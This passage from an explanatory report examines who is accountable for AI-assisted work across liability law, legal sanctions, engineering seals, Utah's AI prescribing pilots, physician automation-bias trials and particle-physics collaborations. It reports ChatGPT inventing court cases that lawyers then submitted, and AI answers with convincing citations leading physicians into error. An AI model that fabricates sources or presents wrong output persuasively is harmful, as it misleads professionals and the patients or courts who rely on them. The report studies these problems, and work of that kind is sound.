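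European product liability law is similar. An Austrian newspaper printed inaccurate health advice about using a plant, and a reader who followed it was harmed. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the article was not a defective product, so the publisher could not be held liable under product liability law without proof of fault. Injured readers can still bring fault-based claims under national law.

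### The AI developer and the EU directive

Under product liability, the patients would not have to prove that the developer was careless, only that its product was defective and that the defect injured them. American courts have applied these rules to aeronautical charts, and in 1991 the Ninth Circuit suggested in passing that software might also qualify if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. That remark doesn't settle how a court would treat an AI agent.

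The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if it was developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not for purely financial loss.

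The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions, or escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It would be hard for a developer to prove this about a tendency to make elementary mistakes, because developers and users have known about that tendency for years.

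But the directive says that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". The published dose is information, and the agent that calculated it is software. The developer would compare the case with the Austrian newspaper's, since patients were harmed because people acted on a false statement they had read. The patients would reply that the agent's only function was to calculate a dose, and that it did so defectively. The developer seems to have the better argument, because a researcher chose to publish the result and a hospital chose to adopt it. The developer's position would be much weaker if the hospital had used the agent to set each patient's dose directly.

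EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft legislation. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally cannot sue a company under the directive itself, because directives bind governments, not private parties.

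The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December. Earlier products remain under the old directive, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. An agent behind an already published paper would therefore normally fall under the old rules. An update that substantially modified an existing system could bring it under the new ones.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules for AI companies, while a leading centre-right member says the EU's AI Act is enough.

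### What terms of service can shift

AI developers commonly use their terms of service to shift risk to the customer. A developer may tell users to verify the output, disclaim any promise that it is accurate, and cap what the developer will pay if it is wrong. Some also require business customers to reimburse them if a third party sues the developer.

The university in the dosing case may have accepted such terms, but the patients did not. A cap could stop the university from recovering its losses from the developer, but it would not limit what the patients can claim. A reimbursement clause could even make the university cover what the developer owes the patients. The EU directive bars developers from limiting or excluding their liability to an injured person by contract. Contract terms may still matter indirectly, because a court considers a product's instructions when deciding whether it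 is defective. A developer that had warned users to check every calculation would argue that nobody was entitled to expect a reliable dose.

Contracts have more effect on financial losses, which the directive does not cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes the client bear losses from its AI agent. A hospital that spent money replacing its dosing protocol would have to rely on its contracts or national law.

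### Fraud on the funder

The US False Claims Act lets the government recover money from those who obtain it through false claims. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists four elements: someone made a claim for payment, the claim was false, the person knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and the falsehood could have influenced the decision to pay. A private whistleblower can bring the case and receive a share of the proceeds.

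In a case that did not concern AI, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute agreed in December 2025 to pay $15 million to settle allegations under the act, according to the Justice Department's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*. The institute admitted that researchers had used six NIH grants for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data, and that a supervising researcher had not provided enough oversight. Another researcher had won four grants with applications that discussed a flawed article without disclosing its problems. Sholto David, the critic of penalties for retraction, brought the whistleblower claim and received $2,625,000. Because the institute settled, no court determined whether it was liable.

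The university could be liable for a false claim if it used the wrong dose to obtain federal money, for example in an application for a follow-up grant, but not merely for publishing it. The Justice Department confirmed in June 2026 testimony that negligence is insufficient, so an honest failure to notice the unit error would not make the university liable. The government would have a much stronger case if the agent had flagged the units in its log and the researcher had applied for the grant anyway. A successful case would return the government's money but would not compensate the six patients.

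NYU's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025) predicts that AI will make honest error harder to distinguish from fraud. It concerns companies that supply AI to the government, but a grant case would raise the same difficulty, since a false result could end up in an application without anyone intending or noticing it.

### When courts penalise lawyers

Lawyers in US federal courts are more directly liable for what they sign. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its factual and legal claims. If they have not, a judge can penalise them without proof of an injury or a duty of care.

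In the early landmark case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, records this case and later ones in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held about 712 decisions worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States.

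Many of these cases involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts only the US decisions in the database that involve a lawyer, and finds 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 466, more than twice the 2025 total.

Penalties vary widely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge imposed sanctions of $3,000 on two lawyers in November 2026. A third lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute, had also broken the rules of professional conduct but took responsibility and paid nothing. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) describes a $30,000 fine from a federal appeals court and a total of $109,700 in sanctions and costs against one lawyer in Oregon. Courts can also suspend lawyers. Ohio's supreme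 court indefinitely suspended one in November for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

The totals show no sign that sanctions have reduced the number of fabricated citations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) counted more than 220 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026. But more lawyers now use AI, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases, so the number of decisions could rise even if sanctions had made each user more careful. Nobody can calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no fabrications.

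This is discouraging for science, because courts are better placed to catch and punish false claims. An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up every citation, and a judge can impose a penalty within the same case. Nobody had a comparable reason to check the dosing paper against the patient records.

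## Professional sign-off in medicine and engineering

Engineers and doctors, like lawyers, are personally responsible for work they sign, even if someone else prepared it. Their professions have rules about what they must do before signing, and researchers have tested how often doctors notice mistakes in AI output. Nobody seems to have run similar tests on scientists who approve AI-written papers, so the medical experiments are probably the best guide to how reliable an author's approval is.

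### What an engineer's seal certifies

A licensed engineer in the United States stamps finished plans with a personal seal. Besides showing approval, as a signature alone would, the seal certifies that the engineer holds a state licence, is competent in the field and was in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines responsible charge as being "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions or supervise and control the people who make them, and reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them is not enough.

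North Carolina's rule, summarised in NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work and be able to answer questions about the decisions in it. NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed* adds that the engineer must have and use the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress. The engineer can supervise subcontractors in this way as well as employees, so the test is control over the work. In effect, an engineer must be able to answer for the work in order to seal it, while ICMJE's criteria do not clearly set the same condition for authorship.

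Engineers must leave work outside their field to someone licensed and competent to do it. The state board can discipline an engineer by restricting their practice, requiring more education or making them retake an exam. People injured by a bad design can also sue the engineer for negligence, and they can usually establish a duty of care more easily than the patients in the dosing example could.

AI has not changed these duties. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), North Carolina's licensing board holds engineers completely responsible however much AI contributed. To show that they were in responsible charge, engineers must keep their calculations, their drawings, and the AI's input and output data. The *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024) from ACEC, the engineering firms' trade association, are less strict. They say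 only that firms "will likely want" human quality control, such as an independent review by the person in responsible charge.

### An ethics opinion on sealed AI work

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board considered a case of AI-drafted work. A client had hired "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer, to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the site's infrastructure. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired, so Engineer A used AI tools to draft both the report and the design documents.

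Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, and then sealed it. Engineer A gave the design documents only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions in them, and the documents also lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The board did not object to the use of AI in itself. It decided that Engineer A's careful review had kept the report under their direction and control, though it criticised them for uploading the client's information without permission and leaving out technical citations. But it found that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge of the design. The board compares using AI to giving a problem to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the constraints in advance, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it.

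The verdict on the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition, which rules out review after the fact. The best explanation may be that Engineer A had been observing the site for over a year, supplied the information and refined the draft with further prompts. A scientist who returns after two weeks to find that an agent has designed and run a study and written the paper could not claim as much involvement, however carefully they read it.

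The opinion is also inconsistent about disclosure. Its discussion says that AI shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure, but its conclusion says Engineer A had no obligation to tell the client unless their contract required it. Most leading journals have stricter disclosure rules. NSPE's opinions offer ethical guidance and, as its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* notes, are not legal advice.

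### A doctor's signature

A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible if it harms the patient. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American licensing boards, adopted guidance under which physicians keep this responsibility when they use AI and should apply their own judgement to its recommendations. A doctor therefore can't defend a bad decision just by saying the software suggested it.

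Medicine does not seem to have an equivalent of NSPE's requirement that engineers take part from conception to completion. A doctor may approve a recommendation that someone else drafted, as long as the doctor really assesses it. An author's approval of an AI-written manuscript is therefore more like a doctor's approval of AI advice than like an engineer's seal, and the doctor's approval depends heavily on the quality of the review.

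### Utah's AI prescriptions

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Utah has allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. The one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026. Adults with mild to moderate acne upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, all of them topical. Physicians' oversight loosens in three stages:

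1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample of the prescriptions each week.

Only the first stage involves sign-off, because from the second stage onwards the patient may have the drug before a physician reviews the decision. Later review is more like a retraction, since it can correct a mistake only after it has been made. That risk is reasonable with acne creams but would be much less so with blood thinners.

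Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's output. But a state can waive only its own laws, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is an open question whether federal law treats the system as a medical device or restricts prescribing to licensed humans.

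An earlier Utah pilot, also in three phases, began in January 2026 and lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. According to Drug Topics (2026), a Doctronic physician will still appear as the prescriber in the later phases, when the AI decides alone. The record would then attribute to the physician a judgement they never made, and a patient with a complaint might blame them simply because there was no other human to name. Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems the system creates. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out the company's responsibility. The state also agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription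 Renewals* (2026).

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They objected that the state had not consulted the board before making the agreement. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was safe because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and pointed out that the board has only an advisory role.

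Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, which brought the share of renewals that at least one physician judged appropriate to 97%. Nolla similarly says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. Agreement rates would be high both for a very accurate system and for one whose reviewers rarely notice its mistakes.

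### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong, and a reviewer rejects a share *d* of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The share of approved outputs that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ed*)

If the AI's error rate *e* is 5%, 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of these errors rejects 30 outputs and approves 970, of which 20 (2.1%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches only 20% rejects 10 and approves 990, of which 40 (4.0%) are wrong, so sign-off barely improves on the AI's own error rate.

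The value of *d* is therefore crucial, and it seems to be low for many kinds of medical work. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study of this bias, done before doctors commonly used language models, in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

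Language models cause similar problems. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and that 75% of participants considered the drafts safe. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, so *d* was about a third.

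*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in dermatology. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, saw an AI system's answer with its citations, and could then change their own. Seeing the AI's answers raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physicians ended up with the right answer in only 31 of those, or 34%.

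In all 31 cases, the physician had known the right answer beforehand. In the other 44 cases where the AI was wrong, the physician had also started with a wrong answer and never reached the right one. This is a small sample of exam-style questions, but it suggests that reviewers seldom catch an error on a point they don't already understand.

Citations seemed to make the AI's wrong answers more persuasive. When physicians started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation did. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign convincing citations, so other features of the questions may explain part of the difference. The finding should still worry scientists, because AI-written papers also come with plausible citations.

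The formula assumes that reviewers never reject correct output, but the same counts show that the physicians finished with a wrong answer in about 10% of the decisions where the AI was right. The AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better to accept its every answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that randomised trials have also found that physicians with AI help do not automatically outperform the AI alone. Review can therefore add errors as well as remove them, though sign-off still has a use because a physician may catch rare but dangerous mistakes that average accuracy hides.

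If *d* is a third and *e* is 5%, 3.4% of approved outputs are wrong. A paper with 20 AI-generated claims, each with an independent 3.4% chance of being wrong, would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one error after review. A low *d* would also make Utah's first stage less informative. If 2% of the acne prescriptions were wrong and physicians noticed every mistake, they would have a 13% chance of finding none among the first 100 patients. If they noticed only a third of the mistakes, that chance would be 51%.

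### A randomised trial of wrong advice

Physicians trained to use AI are also misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

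Physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three flawed cases accounted for the whole difference, physicians lost about 28 points on each. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Half the recommendations given to the flawed-advice group were wrong, far more than most physicians would encounter in practice. Physicians might be more alert to errors from a tool that fails so often than from one that rarely fails.

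A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the warning depends on the other models detecting the mistake, and in Schwartz's physics project, systems from three companies all missed the same terms.

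Asking the AI to explain itself has had mixed results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with radiology cases, found that explanations of the model's reasoning helped physicians correct its errors. But *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

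Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of physicians who had not. The physicians who received assessments evidently weren't copying them wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show what they did when an assessment was wrong.

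Human review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of AI systems that write clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers of such notes can compare the text with a recording or with their memory of the consultation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Scientists who measured the data themselves are in a similar position to a doctor checking a note, unlike those whose agent chose the method and ran the analysis.

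### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers could also get worse at catching errors if they stop doing the work themselves. A 2025 Polish study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors' centres introduced AI for other procedures. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload might explain some of the decline.

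Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After AI was removed, the share was 36.3%, which did not differ significantly from the starting level once adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

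The Norwegian study had a better design for this question because it followed the same doctors through all three phases, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Both studies concern spotting polyps on a screen, so they provide little evidence on whether a statistician who hands every analysis to an agent will get worse at recognising a faulty one.

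### Which conditions authors meet

Anyone can submit a scientific paper without a licence, and no board can restrict researchers to subjects they understand. The closest equivalents to such controls are arXiv's one-year ban and funders' bars on applicants, but arXiv's ban blocks only one route to publication, and funders' bars affect a researcher's funding more than their right to publish.

Journals expect authors to be competent, but nobody tests this. Part of Levy's objection was that many co-authors can't follow one another's work. In engineering, another licensed person takes charge of each part that falls outside the first engineer's field. A research team can do the same by having a statistician check the agent's statistics. A scientist working alone with an agent may have nobody to ask, and the dermatology study suggests that they will miss most errors outside their expertise.

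Authors can take more time than doctors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while Schwartz could spend two weeks on one calculation because no patient was waiting for it. But no rule requires authors to use that time, and agents can produce work in a few weeks that a team would need months to review.

The power to refuse is the condition that authors meet best. ICMJE's criteria require every author to approve the final version, so any of them can withhold approval before publication. A physician in the second stage of Utah's pilot has no equivalent power. Even so, a doctoral student may find it hard to refuse a supervisor. The power can also come too late, because an author who first sees the work as a finished manuscript had no say in how the agent designed the study.

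Under Resnik and colleagues' duty of oversight, scientists should stay involved throughout a project, much as engineers must under responsible charge. But an engineer who seals work without that involvement can lose the right to practise in a field, while a scientist who submits a paper without it will usually face no penalty unless someone finds an error.

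## Shared responsibility in very large collaborations

An engineer may seal a design only after supervising it, but particle physicists routinely sign papers about work they neither did nor supervised. Their experiments need thousands of people, so nobody can follow everything the others do. If physicists can share responsibility for such papers, scientists who rely on AI agents could perhaps do something similar.

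### Hyperauthorship

Cronin (2001), in *Hyperauthorship*, argued that very large collaborations were undermining classical assumptions about authorship. Cronin worried most about biomedicine, where honorific authorship (naming someone who did little of the work) had made it hard to tell who was accountable for a paper. Davenport and Cronin (2001), in *Who dunnit?*, used the term hyperauthorship for papers with scores or even hundreds of authors, where it is often unclear what each person did.

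Author lists in physics have since grown well beyond hundreds of names. *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015) pools data from ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It has more than 5,000 authors, according to Editage's *The rise of mass authorship and fractional authorship*. The byline lists "F.M. Giorgi" twice, and only the institute numbers distinguish the two entries. A reader with a question about the measurement would learn almost nothing from this list about whom to ask.

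### How a collaboration approves a result

The collaboration itself knows whom to ask, because a paper goes through a long internal review before release. Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues (2020), in *A continuous integration and web framework*, describe how ATLAS does it:

1. **Analysis.** A small team does the analysis and writes the draft. Conveners, who coordinate the working groups for about two years at a time, oversee it.
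2. **Internal review.** An editorial board examines the analysis and its documentation, and decides whether it is worth publishing in the proposed form.
3. **First circulation.** The whole collaboration receives the draft, and a meeting discusses the comments.
4. **Second circulation.** The collaboration receives the draft again, and another meeting closes it to further editing.
5. **Sign-off.** The chair of the publication committee signs off the paper. The spokesperson, who is "ultimately responsible for the scientific quality" of ATLAS results, then reviews it and signs it off, or has a delegate do so.
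6. **Release.** ATLAS posts the paper as a preprint and submits it to a journal under the collaboration's author list. The analysis team and editorial board help to answer each of the journal's questions.

CDF, an American collider experiment, had a similar system. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) reports that CDF's working groups frequently found flaws in logic and data handling, and that drafts kept circulating until the collaboration reached a consensus. When a large collaboration has a review process this thorough, CERN does not normally add its own internal refereeing.

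*The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (2024) points out that circulating a draft gives hundreds or thousands of co-authors a chance to comment. Not all of them necessarily read it. A physicist who spent years building one part of a detector may have little to say about a statistical fit, and may reasonably leave it to others.

An outsider's questions about an ATLAS paper would probably go to these people:

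| Question | Who could answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did you leave out these collisions? | The analysis team |
| Was this part of the detector working properly? | The project group for that part |
| Did the computers process the data correctly? | The computing group |
| Why did you accept this estimate of the uncertainty? | The analysis team and the editorial board |
| Why did ATLAS decide to publish? | The editorial board and the spokesperson |

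Most of the authors could answer at most one or two of these questions, but for each question there is someone who can.

### Contributors and guarantors

In medicine, some co-authors have been unable to answer any questions about the research. *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?* describes the fraudulent papers of John Darsee and Robert Slutsky, who had given authorship to colleagues with little or no involvement in the work. Some of these colleagues were happy to take the credit but disowned the papers when questions arose.

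*When Authorship Fails* (Rennie, Yank and Emanuel, 1997) proposed replacing authors with contributors. A paper would name everyone who took part and describe what each had done, so that people would take credit and responsibility for their actual work. Some contributors would also be guarantors, who would vouch for the integrity of the whole paper. Cronin called replacing authors with lists of contributors the "radical model".

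Journals adopted only part of this. ICMJE strongly encourages editors to adopt a contributorship policy, and some journals publish a statement of what each author did. But ICMJE kept authorship and puts lesser contributors in the acknowledgements, and its authorship rules do not require a guarantor. The nearest equivalent is the corresponding author, who should be available after publication to respond to critiques. However, the corresponding author's main job is to communicate with the journal, and a good administrator could do most of that without being able to defend the science.

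ICMJE's rules for large groups are also stricter than particle physicists could realistically follow. ICMJE expects every named member of a group to meet all four authorship criteria, approve the final manuscript and have full confidence in the others' work. Under these rules, the Higgs paper would presumably have a much shorter byline, with most of the 5,000 people listed as non-author collaborators.

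Contribution statements suit AI-assisted research quite well, because one like Schwartz's shows readers which parts no human did. But Rennie and colleagues wanted contributors to accept responsibility as well as credit, and an AI system can't accept responsibility. The guarantor is therefore the more important half of their proposal for AI-assisted papers, but ICMJE left it out. When an AI agent has done the statistics, a critic needs to know which human has agreed to vouch for them.

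### Whether anyone can vouch for the whole

A guarantor may be promising something that no one can deliver. The philosophers Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg argue that in radically collaborative research, which spreads the work over many people with different expertise, there may be nobody in a position to vouch for the result. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People in different places and disciplines make many choices of method that no central manager can fully specify or monitor.
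2. Each choice trades the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a real effect. The right balance depends partly on how bad each mistake would be, which is a judgement about values.
3. Different contributors strike this balance differently, often without recording it.
4. The final claim depends on all these choices, so nobody can say exactly what standard of evidence it meets.

Suppose 30 hospitals test a drug. Doctors at one hospital record every mild headache as a side effect because they don't want to miss a danger. Doctors at another record only headaches that need treatment because they don't want a useful drug rejected over minor complaints. Both policies are defensible, but the trial's overall rate of side effects combines counts made under both, and the lead author may not know it. A detailed protocol would fix this problem but can't anticipate every choice.

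*Against Authorship*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that multi-site medical trials and high-energy physics both have "no unified perspective from which claims can be justified". This seems truer of the trials than of physics. In the ATLAS physics collaboration, an editorial board examines the whole analysis, and people who disagree with a choice get two chances to object before the paper goes out. The process still involves value judgements, but it makes some of them explicit.

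Even so, the spokesperson has not personally checked the detector's alignment or the simulation code. The spokesperson can honestly say that the right people checked each part and that the collaboration dealt with every objection raised. That is enough to make someone accountable for the paper, although they are answerable for the review process and only partly for the physics. Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg could therefore be right that nobody has all the reasons for a claim, and someone could still be accountable for it. The same distinction applies to Levy's use of this kind of research as a precedent for AI authorship.

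### OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos

A collaboration can also publish a mistake. In September 2011 the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos (very light particles that pass through rock) sent 730 kilometres from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. If true, this would have overturned a basic principle of physics. The team had spent six months cross-checking the result and asked other scientists to scrutinise it.

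In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of particles and got almost the same result. This ruled out some errors in matching neutrinos to the pulses that produced them. But the repeat used the same timing equipment at Gran Sasso, so a fault in that equipment would have affected both measurements.

In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, a preprint that the collaboration later corrected, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) explain how they found the problem. In December 2011 they measured how long a timing signal took to travel down an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre to the underground clock. It took 73 nanoseconds longer than it had in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February 2012 they had traced the difference to a badly connected cable, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive early. They also found that the clock was running slightly fast, which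 partly cancelled the first error.

Another experiment, LVD, helped to establish when the cable fault began. Its detector was about 160 metres from OPERA, and particles from cosmic rays sometimes passed through OPERA and then LVD. The time difference between the two detectors had jumped around August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when OPERA's team reconnected the fibre. The fault was therefore present for all the data behind the announcement. After the corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds. This result is consistent with the speed of light.

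OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, bore the most visible consequences. Both resigned after a vote of no confidence. Reich (2012), in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*, reports that a majority of the board representing the member institutions voted against them, but not the two thirds needed to remove them. Gizmodo's *Two leaders of “Faster-Than-Light” Neutrino Team Resign* gives the count as 16 of 29 leaders, which matches the 55% that a group leader told Physics World.

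The dispute was more about the decision to announce than about the cable. VOA reported that tensions had grown since Ereditato went public before independent confirmation or peer review. Ereditato replied that it was right to release an "uncomfortable" result and then look for an explanation. The physicist Matthew Strassler asked why the team had not done the decisive checks first, which seems a fair criticism. The team had last measured the fibre's delay before the fault appeared, and repeating the measurement before September 2011 would have exposed the fault.

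OPERA found its own error within months, with some help from a neighbouring experiment, and two leaders lost their positions over it. None of these accounts names the person who left the cable loose. The error may have been attributable to a technician or to nobody in particular, but the leaders were accountable for publishing it. Both are still listed as authors on the corrected paper.

### When agents do the analysis

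Physicists have already tried replacing much of a collaboration's work with AI. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code a physics objective, guidance on how such analyses normally proceed, and archived data from CERN experiments. The agents chose which collisions to use, estimated the background and the uncertainties, did the statistics and wrote the reports. Other agents acted as the different tiers of internal reviewers, and each phase had to pass their review before the next could start. A human stepped in at one formal point, before the agents looked at the real data in the region that would decide the result.

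One of the analyses was a new measurement of how sprays of particles split, using data from CERN's previous large collider. Moreno and colleagues examined this result and one other more closely, but they present the analyses mainly as a demonstration, not as legitimate scientific results. They want experts to check and understand any AI-assisted analysis, and the collaboration to scrutinize it internally as it does its other papers. They write that humans must "be held publicly accountable for their mistakes".

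If ATLAS adopted such agents and kept its human review, little would change for most ATLAS authors. They already trust analyses they did not do, and it may not matter much to them whether a student or an agent wrote the code. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1991 that scientists generally have to trust work done by others. Much more would change for the analysis team, which is the group that can explain why the paper leaves out certain collisions. If agents made that choice, there might be no person who could explain it to the editorial board.

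The agents would also have nothing to lose. A doctoral student who hides a problem from an editorial board risks their career, and a convener who lets it pass risks the respect of colleagues they will work with for decades. Reputation is an imperfect incentive, as Darsee and Slutsky showed, but agents lack even that, so any such pressure has to act through the people who use them.

AI reviewers may miss the same errors as the agents they review, much as OPERA's repeat measurement used the same faulty cable. Moreno and colleagues used the same model for the agents that did the work, reviewed it and settled disputes. If three reviewers each miss a third of errors independently, 1 in 27 errors (about 4%) gets past all of them. If they all miss the same errors, a third get through, the same as with one reviewer. Human reviewers from the same field aren't fully independent either, but they come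 from different institutions and have different experience.

The agents might leave a better record of their work than people do. They can add entries to their system's log but can't alter old ones, so a human can trace what happened. OPERA, by contrast, had to reconstruct the history of its cable from cosmic-ray data. A good log would make an error in an AI analysis much easier to date, but someone would still have to suspect the error and know how to read the log.

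The comparison with large collaborations therefore supports dividing the supervision of AI agents among several people. Five physicists who each direct agents on one part of a study, and understand that part well enough to defend it, are in much the same position as an ATLAS analysis team. A single physicist who approves all five parts after reading the final draft is more like a spokesperson, but has no collaborators who can defend the individual parts.

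### What German physicists proposed

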